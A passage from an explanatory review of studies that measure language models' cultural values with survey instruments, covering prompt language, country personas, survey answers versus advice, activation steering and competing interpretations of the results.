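The forecasts were most useful where a country differs from the models' default in a well-known way. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries where they improved the match most. Religion was the easiest subject to forecast, and trust in institutions was much harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4's forecasts improved the match by 0.025 at most, and Qwen's made it worse.

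The forecast hardly measures a model's values, since it depends on what the model knows about Egyptians. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a smaller model built for Arabic speakers. Its forecasts for the three Arab countries moved away from people's answers (−0.022), while the four general models' forecasts all moved closer. This makes sense if the forecast tests knowledge, which larger models tend to have more of, but it would be strange if the forecast tested whether a model shares Arab values.

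The persona result depends on both what the model knows about a country and how well a prompt can steer it to answer as someone from there. GPT-5.4 evidently described other countries better than it answered as people from them, much as the models in Meister and colleagues' study stated opinions more accurately than they simulated them. A researcher who used only the persona prompt would have underestimated what GPT-5.4 knew.

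The prompt that mentions the user's country comes closest to measuring a default, because it doesn't specify whether the country should affect the answer. But the answer could change for several reasons, such as a tendency to agree with the user or an interpretation of the question as being about the user's own society.

Even the forecasts weren't entirely free of the model's own leaning, because every English prompt, including the forecast, ended with an instruction to pick, if unsure, the option that "best matches your view". A model that took this literally would have given its own opinion where it had the least information about the country. The true advantage of forecasting may therefore be larger than the table shows.

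### Six models between America and China

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, from December 2025, looked more closely at the United States and China. James Luther and Donald Brown gave Hofstede's 24 questions to four GPT models and two DeepSeek models, in English and in Chinese. Each prompt named either the United States, China or no country. Each model completed the questionnaire 20 times under each of the six combinations, for a total of 17,280 answers.

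The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the gaps on the six Hofstede dimensions. Luther and Brown call a distance of up to 90 a strong alignment. These are the distances from China:

| Model | English, no country | Chinese, no country | English, told Chinese | Chinese, told Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 298.5 | 233.5 | 176.75 | 243.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245.25 | 195.75 | 170.5 | 221.5 |
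| GPT-4 | 127.75 | 227.75 | 161 | 230 |
| GPT-4o | 215.5 | 186 | 114.75 | 122.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 89.25 | 160.5 | 93.25 |
| GPT-5 | 222.75 | 213 | 164.25 | 148.75 |
| Average | 225 | 191 | 158 | 177 |

On average, naming China in English worked best and naming it in Chinese did somewhat worse, which is consistent with Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. Switching to Chinese reduced the distance from China by 15 percent across all six models, but this was largely due to GPT-4.1. Without that model, the reduction was 5 percent.

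Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China under all six conditions. The closest match with the United States in the study, a distance of 63.25, came from DeepSeek-V3 answering in Chinese as an average person from China. GPT-5, by contrast, overshot China's individualism score of 20 when told in English to be Chinese, falling from 85 to −6.

The distances have limited meaning because they depend on constants in Hofstede's formulas that researchers set themselves. Luther and Brown chose theirs so that the models' scores would be centered on 50. Using other models or prompts would have changed the constants, and with them every model's distance from both countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left the constants at zero and compared only the relative positions of countries.

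The other problem is that the condition with no country still assigns a perspective, so it isn't a default. Its prompt told the model that it was an average person, and questions about the respondent became questions about "the average person". One of them asks how proud the average person is to be a citizen of their country. A model given this question in Chinese could reasonably answer as if the country were China. If so, part of the shift between languages comes from predicting the answers of a population that the prompt never names.

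### A dispute over Chinese and English

The best-known evidence that language changes a model's apparent culture comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*), which used tests from cultural psychology instead of value surveys. Some tests measure social orientation, which is independent if people see themselves mainly as individuals and interdependent if they see themselves as part of a group. Others measure cognitive style. Analytic thinkers focus on an object or person and apply formal rules, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to context and relationships. For example, holistic thinkers are more likely to explain someone's behavior by their situation than by their personality.

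GPT's answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English. Lu and colleagues repeated the tests with ERNIE, a Chinese model, and reported the same tendencies. According to MIT Sloan (2025), where Lu teaches, these tendencies also affected practical output such as advertising slogans.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute this. They object that the original study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task, and that its items were not public. So they wrote 30 to 60 items of their own for each experiment and gave them to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. They found no overall effect of language in any of their four main experiments. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish their critique because, in the editors' view, it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.

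Their results don't rule out language effects in particular models. Language made a significant difference in seven of the 32 combinations of eight models and four experiments, while one would expect only one or two by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. But the effects were scattered. GPT was sensitive to language in two experiments and ERNIE in one, while Gemini, Claude and Grok showed no significant effect in any. This counts somewhat against Lu and colleagues' broader claim, because a stable cultural tendency should appear in more than one kind of task.

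Sun and Wang's study is also not an exact replication of the one by Lu and colleagues. In the experiment on explaining behavior, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages. That instruction specified the culture that the Chinese language was supposed to suggest, so it could easily have hidden a difference between the languages. They also made the models justify every answer, which Lu and colleagues had not done.

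### Why the studies disagree about language

The studies disagree partly about what counts as an effect. Lu and colleagues asked whether the answers change in the direction psychologists would predict. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used a harder test, asking whether the changes match differences between real populations. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found a small average improvement from using a local language, so their results conflict less than they seem to with Liu and colleagues' finding that it improved the match in over 82 percent of comparisons. They consider language a weak cue mainly because naming a culture worked much better.

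The effect of the prompt's language depends heavily on which questions are asked. When only the language changed, the correlation with people's answers across countries was 0.62 for the question on casual sex, 0.55 for the importance of religion, and −0.24 for whether science and technology have made the world better off. A researcher could therefore conclude that changing the language works quite well or that it works badly, depending on whether they studied sexual morality and religion or attitudes to science.

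Politics may be another subject on which language has a strong effect. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that researchers have found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in training data. Chinese and English texts differ in their claims about the same government, but there is less reason to expect such differences on a question about leisure time.

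Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. The English WVS has an item on "having casual sex". Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that the official German version describes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model that gives stricter answers in German may therefore be judging more extreme behavior. Comparing those answers with German respondents' answers is still fair, because the respondents read the same wording. The comparison is less fair if the model is prompted in English to answer as a German, because the English question is milder than the one Germans answered.

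A slight difference in wording can have a large effect when a score depends on few items. In Luther and Brown's study, thrift means "not spending more than needed" in English, but something closer to "not overspending" in Chinese. Under Hofstede's formula, a one-point change on this item moves the long-term orientation score by 40 points, more than half the gap between the United States and China.

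Studies that use the same questionnaire can reach opposite conclusions about the effect of prompt language if they test different models. Switching the prompt to Chinese moved GPT-4.1 about 151 points closer to China but moved GPT-4 100 points further away.

Finally, the studies read the answers differently. Sun and Wang set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0. Luther and Brown set it to 2, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used 1 for most of their runs. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likeliest answer. Above that, the probability of an answer is

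q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T)

where p(k) is the model's original probability for answer k and T is the temperature. The table shows what happens to a question with two options when the switch from English to Chinese makes the model less likely to agree:

| Original probability of agreeing, English → Chinese | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% → 40% | 100% → 0% | 60% → 40% | 55% → 45% |
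| 90% → 60% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 60% | 75% → 55% |

At temperature 0, the smaller change looks like a complete reversal and the larger one disappears. At temperature 2, both are visible but reduced.

Researchers could separate the effect of language from the effect of translation by adding a third prompt, the Chinese question translated back into English as literally as possible. If the model's answer matches its answer to the Chinese version, the wording is probably responsible for the difference. If it matches the answer to the original English version, the language itself is the more likely cause.

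## Do survey answers match what models say in ordinary use?

Someone deciding whether to end a pregnancy will probably describe their situation to an assistant and ask what to do, rather than ask it to rate abortion from 1 to 10. Zero-shot survey answers would be much more useful if they predicted that advice, and a few researchers have asked models about the same subjects in both forms.

### Claude's survey answers and its advice

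In March 2026, Pourdavood tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 WVS items, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. In the survey form, Pourdavood told Claude to pick the option that best represented its view, without explaining, and ran each item five times. In the advice form, a user described a dilemma on the same subject. In the dilemma for the homosexuality item, a parent has just learned that their 19-year-old son is gay. The grandparents want the parent to tell the son it is wrong, the parent's wife wants to support him, and the parent asks what to do.

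The survey answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28). The United States came 14th, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 items that Claude answered more than once, its answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. These are four of them:

| Item | Claude's answer | Range of country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
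| The death penalty is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| An army takeover as a feature of democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87 to 8.58 |
| Income equality (1–10) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

The first three rows are less remarkable than they look, because national averages almost never reach the end of a scale. That explanation fits the last row less well, because 2 is not the end of the scale and the nearest country is more than two points away.

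In the advice form, Claude answered each dilemma once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries, which the prompt named in an opening such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude rated the position of every reply on the original WVS scale. A person also rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings differed from Claude's by less than 0.2 points on average.

Naming a country hardly changed the advice. The shifts averaged 0.108 standard deviations, about half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect, and none of the 12 countries produced a significant shift. The rating stayed the same in three quarters of the comparisons with WVS data. When it changed, it moved toward the country's real answers 83 times and away from them 55 times, so Claude responded somewhat to the user's country.

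Pourdavood also classified how Claude argued in its replies. About 61 percent of the replies presented several views and leaned toward one, 30 percent gave a direct recommendation, and only 3.5 percent left the matter to the user's culture or values. According to the paper's abstract, Claude adjusted its rhetoric to the user's country while keeping its position, but the detailed results show that its rhetoric changed little too. It varied much more by subject, with direct recommendations in 80 percent of replies about gender and family but only 13 percent of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

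Pourdavood concludes that Claude's survey answers and advice express the same values. The main results support this only indirectly, because they compare advice for different countries, not each survey answer with the advice on the same item. The rater also never scored a reply above 9 on a ten-point scale, although several survey answers were 10. Either the advice was a little milder than the survey answers or the rater avoided the ends of the scale.

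The dilemmas also involve other values. A devout parent who considers homosexuality wrong might still advise supporting a son who has just come out, so a supportive reply doesn't imply a 10 on the survey item.

### Removing the survey instruction

Claude might have answered as it did because it was instructed to choose the option that best represents its view. To test this, Pourdavood ran an ablation, removing the instruction and giving Claude only the WVS question, again five times per item.

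Without the instruction, refusals rose from 14.9 to 44.4 percent, and Claude refused 22 of the 55 items every time. Its answers to the other 33 hardly changed, correlating at 0.98 with those it gave with the instruction. The largest difference was on prostitution, which Claude rated 5 with the instruction and 7 without it. Pourdavood infers that the instruction gives Claude permission to express values it already has.

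That seems right for the 33 items, but the experiment cannot test it on the 22 that Claude refused, because they have no second answer to compare. Many of these concerned religion or which groups people would accept as neighbors. Claude readily rejects the claim that men make better leaders than women but often declines to say whether it believes in God, so its profile depends more on the subjects it does answer questions about. The bare questions also kept their original wording and answer options, so the ablation tests the effect of the instruction, not of the whole survey format.

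### Survey items turned into dilemmas

Researchers can also avoid refusals by asking for a decision. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, replaces the question about religion with a workplace policy. A company may swap its religious holidays for elective ones, and the model has to support the change (A) or oppose it (B). The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a pool of such scenarios about family, work and law, covering the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, and selected 600 of them. They then read the probabilities of the two letters:

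P = p(secular or self-expressive option) / [p(A) + p(B)]

To place a model on the map, they rescaled P to the original survey scale. On a ten-point item, the score is 1 + 9P, so a P of 0.9 becomes 9.1.

They tested three small assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. All three looked more secular and self-expressive in the scenarios than in their direct answers to survey questions. When asked directly, Qwen answered 5 or 6 out of 10 on 40 percent of questions, and Llama refused up to 30 percent of the time. The team concludes that direct questions can hide a model's preferences.

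However, the change of scale could produce some of this difference. P measures how reliably a model picks an option, not how strongly the model favors it. Someone with a slight preference for elective holidays might answer 6 on the survey but choose them in every scenario, which would give a P of 1 and a score of 10. People who give the same survey answer can also choose differently in the scenarios. For example, a devout member of a minority faith could welcome elective holidays because they would make room for that faith's festivals.

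The team tested the scenarios on people by asking 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey questions and matching dilemmas. Their answers to the two were significantly related for six of the ten items. With so few respondents, the test could have missed weaker links, but even people don't always make the choice their survey answers suggest.

The team also changed the models' internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They paired each situation with its two opposite choices, recorded the model's activity for both, and averaged the differences to get a direction v. Adding this direction while the model processes a new scenario changes its answer:

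h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model and α sets the strength of the push. Ideally, a push toward secular-rational values would leave the survival versus self-expression axis alone. The team measured how far this failed with

E = movement along the other axis / movement along the intended axis

E would be 0 if only the intended axis moved. It was between 0.72 and 0.81 for the three models, so moving the intended axis by one unit moved the other by about three quarters of a unit.

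The team's explanation is that these values also go together among people. Across countries in the WVS, the two axes correlate at 0.474. Models may have learned secular and self-expressive attitudes together because people who write approvingly about one often approve of the other.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. If the axes are about equally spread out, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis averages only about half a unit higher on the other. The models' axes were more closely linked than that. Some of the extra link could come from the scenarios, if the options written to sound secular also sound tolerant. The setting mattered too, since Llama's E was 0.52 in legal scenarios and 0.81 in workplace ones.

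### Free text with a country persona

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, tested how models answer when they don't have to choose from a list. They gave five models the ten map items in four formats. In two, the models chose from the usual options, listed in the original or reversed order. In the other two, the models answered in free text and were either told to take a clear stance or invited to express themselves freely. GPT-4o matched the free-text answers to survey options, and its matches agreed with the researchers' on 95.7 percent of a sample of 200.

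Every prompt also assigned a persona, a married and educated man under 50 from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. The study therefore tests steerability in different formats, not the default leaning. The table shows the match with people's answers for English prompts, where 100 is perfect, averaged over the five models from the published results:

| Persona | Options | Options reversed | Free text, clear stance | Free text, no demand |
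|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69.2 | 70.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| Bangladesh | 72.8 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 71.6 |
| United States | 58.6 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 66.8 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match people better when the format is less constrained. The American results fit this conclusion well, but the German and Bangladeshi ones are mixed. With only ten items, moving one answer from one end of its scale to the other changes a model's score by ten points, so the smaller differences mean little. The Bengali results can't be used to test the conclusion, because three of the four published scores for each model repeat its English scores, shifted by one column, which looks like a copying error.

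The researchers also gave the models Hofstede's questionnaire and correlated the models' six scores with each country's. Only the free-text formats produced significant correlations, but in English just three of 60 tests were significant, about as many as would be expected by chance.

Free text brought out answers that a list of options would have hidden. When asked about God while answering as a German or an American, some models said that faith is a private matter. Kabir and colleagues read this as an accurate picture of societies that value individual choice. Training models to be cautious could produce the same answer, but caution alone would not explain why they never gave it when answering as Bangladeshis.

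Refusals in free text can also depend on the language of the prompt. For *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected statements in five languages on subjects such as immigration and surrogacy, and asked chat models to respond at length. The models refused more often when the statements were in English, whether originally or in translation.

### How well do questionnaires predict people's choices?

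We should not expect a questionnaire to predict more about a model than it does about a person. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, from October 2026, provides a human comparison in its Re3Culture dataset, which covers more than 700 people in four Asian countries. The participants filled in a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They also answered questions about concrete situations and ranked the values that had guided each answer.

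The team then took pairs of values that a person had ranked differently in a situation and checked whether the questionnaire ranked them in the same order. The orders matched about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People also weighed values differently depending on the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

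The 53 percent probably understates how well questionnaires can predict people's choices. The questionnaire had 21 items, only about two for each of Schwartz's ten values, and a language model translated the participants' choices into those ten categories. Both add errors that pull the result toward 50 percent. Predicting which of two values one person will put first is also harder than telling two populations apart. Still, a model whose questionnaire answers accurately predicted its advice would be more consistent than these participants were.

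The dataset also shows why advice is hard to interpret. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public safety and social order. A rater who recorded only their position would have scored them the same.

### What varies in real conversations

The studies so far all put prepared questions to models or people. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026, uses real conversations instead. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, spread evenly over three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each reply expressed, and the team looked for values that tend to appear together. They found four main axes, including warmth versus rigor and deference versus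 caution.

Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore come away with a better impression of the plan than someone who asks in Russian.

The models also differed, but only modestly. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference. If the conversations are roughly normally distributed, a random one with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 percent of the time. Together, the four axes explain only 15 percent of the variation in the values Claude expresses.

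None of the four is an axis of the cultural map. Claude could hold the same view of abortion in every language and still encourage Hindi speakers more than Russian speakers. Even a reliable value survey leaves out much of what distinguishes one model or language from another in daily use.

### A stable disposition

Researchers interpret survey answers in three different ways. The most familiar view is that the answers reflect a lasting tendency that also shapes what the model says elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' idea of a stable centre is a version of this view.

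Claude probably provides the best evidence for this view. Even at temperature 1, it gave the same answer in every valid run on 40 of 47 items. When it answered without the survey instruction, its answers hardly changed, and naming a country hardly changed its advice. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a nearly identical survey profile, with a correlation of 0.956. Training that rewards similar values in many kinds of conversation could produce all of these results.

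Some evidence also comes from models' internal activity. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on tests of models' values, cites a study in which Zhang and Han gave Schwartz's 57-item value survey to 30 models. A persona vector, a direction in a model's internal activity associated with a character trait, correlated at 0.67 with differences in the survey answers. If the same direction also predicted the advice models give, it would be hard to dismiss the answers as a product of the questionnaire.

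A disposition doesn't have to produce the same answer every time. We would still call someone generous if they usually give to beggars but walk past one when late for a train. A model's answers can therefore vary somewhat with wording or context and still reflect a disposition, as long as their average over many varied situations is stable and differs from one model to another.

### A product of the question format

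Another view is that the profile is an artifact of the questionnaire. A statement such as "It is important to her to help the people around her" is obviously about kindness, and post-training has taught assistants to favor kindness. A model can recognize and endorse every such item, which would make its answers consistent with one another even if it doesn't favor kindness when someone asks it to edit a letter.

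*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes this argument and tests part of it. The study compares questionnaire profiles with profiles based on generation probabilities, which reflect how likely a model is to produce particular replies. Assigning personas to the models shifted their questionnaire answers as one would expect from people with those characteristics, but did not shift the generation probabilities in the same way.

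This view also fits several other findings. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, preferences between cover letters changed with the details of the rating task, and GPT-4o's preference for some countries disappeared once it could choose a neutral option. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that models' answers to different questions were not connected the way people's are, which would be unsurprising if models were responding to each question's cues.

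Results from free text are harder to reconcile with the view. In Meta's study, models also showed the secular, self-expressive leaning in free replies to everyday requests, so the format is very unlikely to have created it. The format could still exaggerate the leaning or determine how it differs between models.

### Many perspectives, with context selecting one

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can continue a text from many perspectives because it has learned from text by people with very different values, and so it does not resemble an individual. In their view, any prompt, even a bare survey question, brings out one of these perspectives, so no prompt can show the model's values independently of a perspective.

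They tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires after material that had nothing to do with values:

- a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke
- the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a kind of music, such as jazz or gospel
- a change of text format, for example to Python or LaTeX code

The researchers asked each question with the answer options in 50 different orders. Conversation topic and text format each significantly affected scores on all ten of Schwartz's values and all six Hofstede dimensions. For instance, ChatGPT scored higher on indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. The music paragraphs affected nine values and four dimensions.

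The researchers compared these shifts with changes in people, using Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average by the standard deviation. ChatGPT's largest shift was 5.86. The largest in the human studies was 0.53, over eight years of early adulthood. But the standard deviation for people measures how much individuals differ from each other, while for ChatGPT it measures how much one model's score varies with the order of the options. A half-point change would give a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is one point across people, but a d of 5 if it is 0.1 across option orders. The shifts were real, but the comparison makes them look much larger than any human change.

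In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) followed this up by measuring whether 21 models ranked Schwartz's ten values in the same order after conversations on different topics. They found large differences between models. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.84 for a post-trained Mixtral model, 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for its base version. By comparison, people's rankings at ages 20 and 28 correlated at 0.59. Every post-trained model was more stable than its base version, so post-training may cause a model with many perspectives to return to the same one most of the time.

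When the researchers told Mixtral to play characters from Tolkien's books, the characters similarly drifted toward a common profile as the conversations went on. The researchers checked whether the characters who scored highest on a value after one conversation also did so after another. The drift lowered the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43.

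The same study tested whether questionnaire scores predict behavior by letting models, playing the characters, give a beggar up to ten coins. In the more stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the best model, so benevolence accounted for less than 9 percent of the variation in giving. These results concern characters played by older models, so they don't show how well a current assistant's default answers would predict its choices.

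### Which observations would favor each view?

The three views make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run on any assistant:

| Experiment | Stable disposition | Product of the format | Many perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for advice on the subject of each survey item | advice matches the survey answers, item by item | little match | match depends on the situation described |
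| Change the answer format and keep everything else | small shifts | large shifts | small shifts, unless the format suggests a different kind of text |
| Put an unrelated conversation before the question | small shifts | small shifts | large shifts that recur with the same conversation |
| Steer a value found with a questionnaire | advice changes too | only questionnaire answers change | advice changes in some contexts |

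*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) shows how the last experiment can work. The researchers looked for internal directions that correspond to Schwartz's values and steered along them. They tested the effect on a questionnaire, on dilemmas that set two values against each other, and on 284 items made from real user queries and model responses.

The evidence so far doesn't favor one view for every model. Claude's steady advice across 12 countries fits the view that a model has a stable disposition, while ChatGPT's answers after conversations about chess and jokes fit the view that it holds many perspectives. But the studies tested different models, two years apart, and varied different things. Mentioning Egypt in one sentence is a weaker test of context than a conversation of several messages.

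A single experiment could combine the first three rows by asking about every subject in several formats and after several unrelated conversations. The researcher would rate all the answers on the same scale and split each one into parts:

answer = subject + effect of the format + effect of the conversation + remainder

The subject term is the model's average position on that subject across all formats and conversations. If this term accounts for most of the variation and differs between models, a stable disposition is the best explanation. If the format term accounts for most of the variation, much of the profile comes from the questionnaire, and if the conversation term does, the model is changing perspective. The remainder includes random variation and cases where a conversation affects answers in only one format. Repeating each prompt would separate these two and show, for example, whether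 a chat about chess changes a model's ratings but not its advice.
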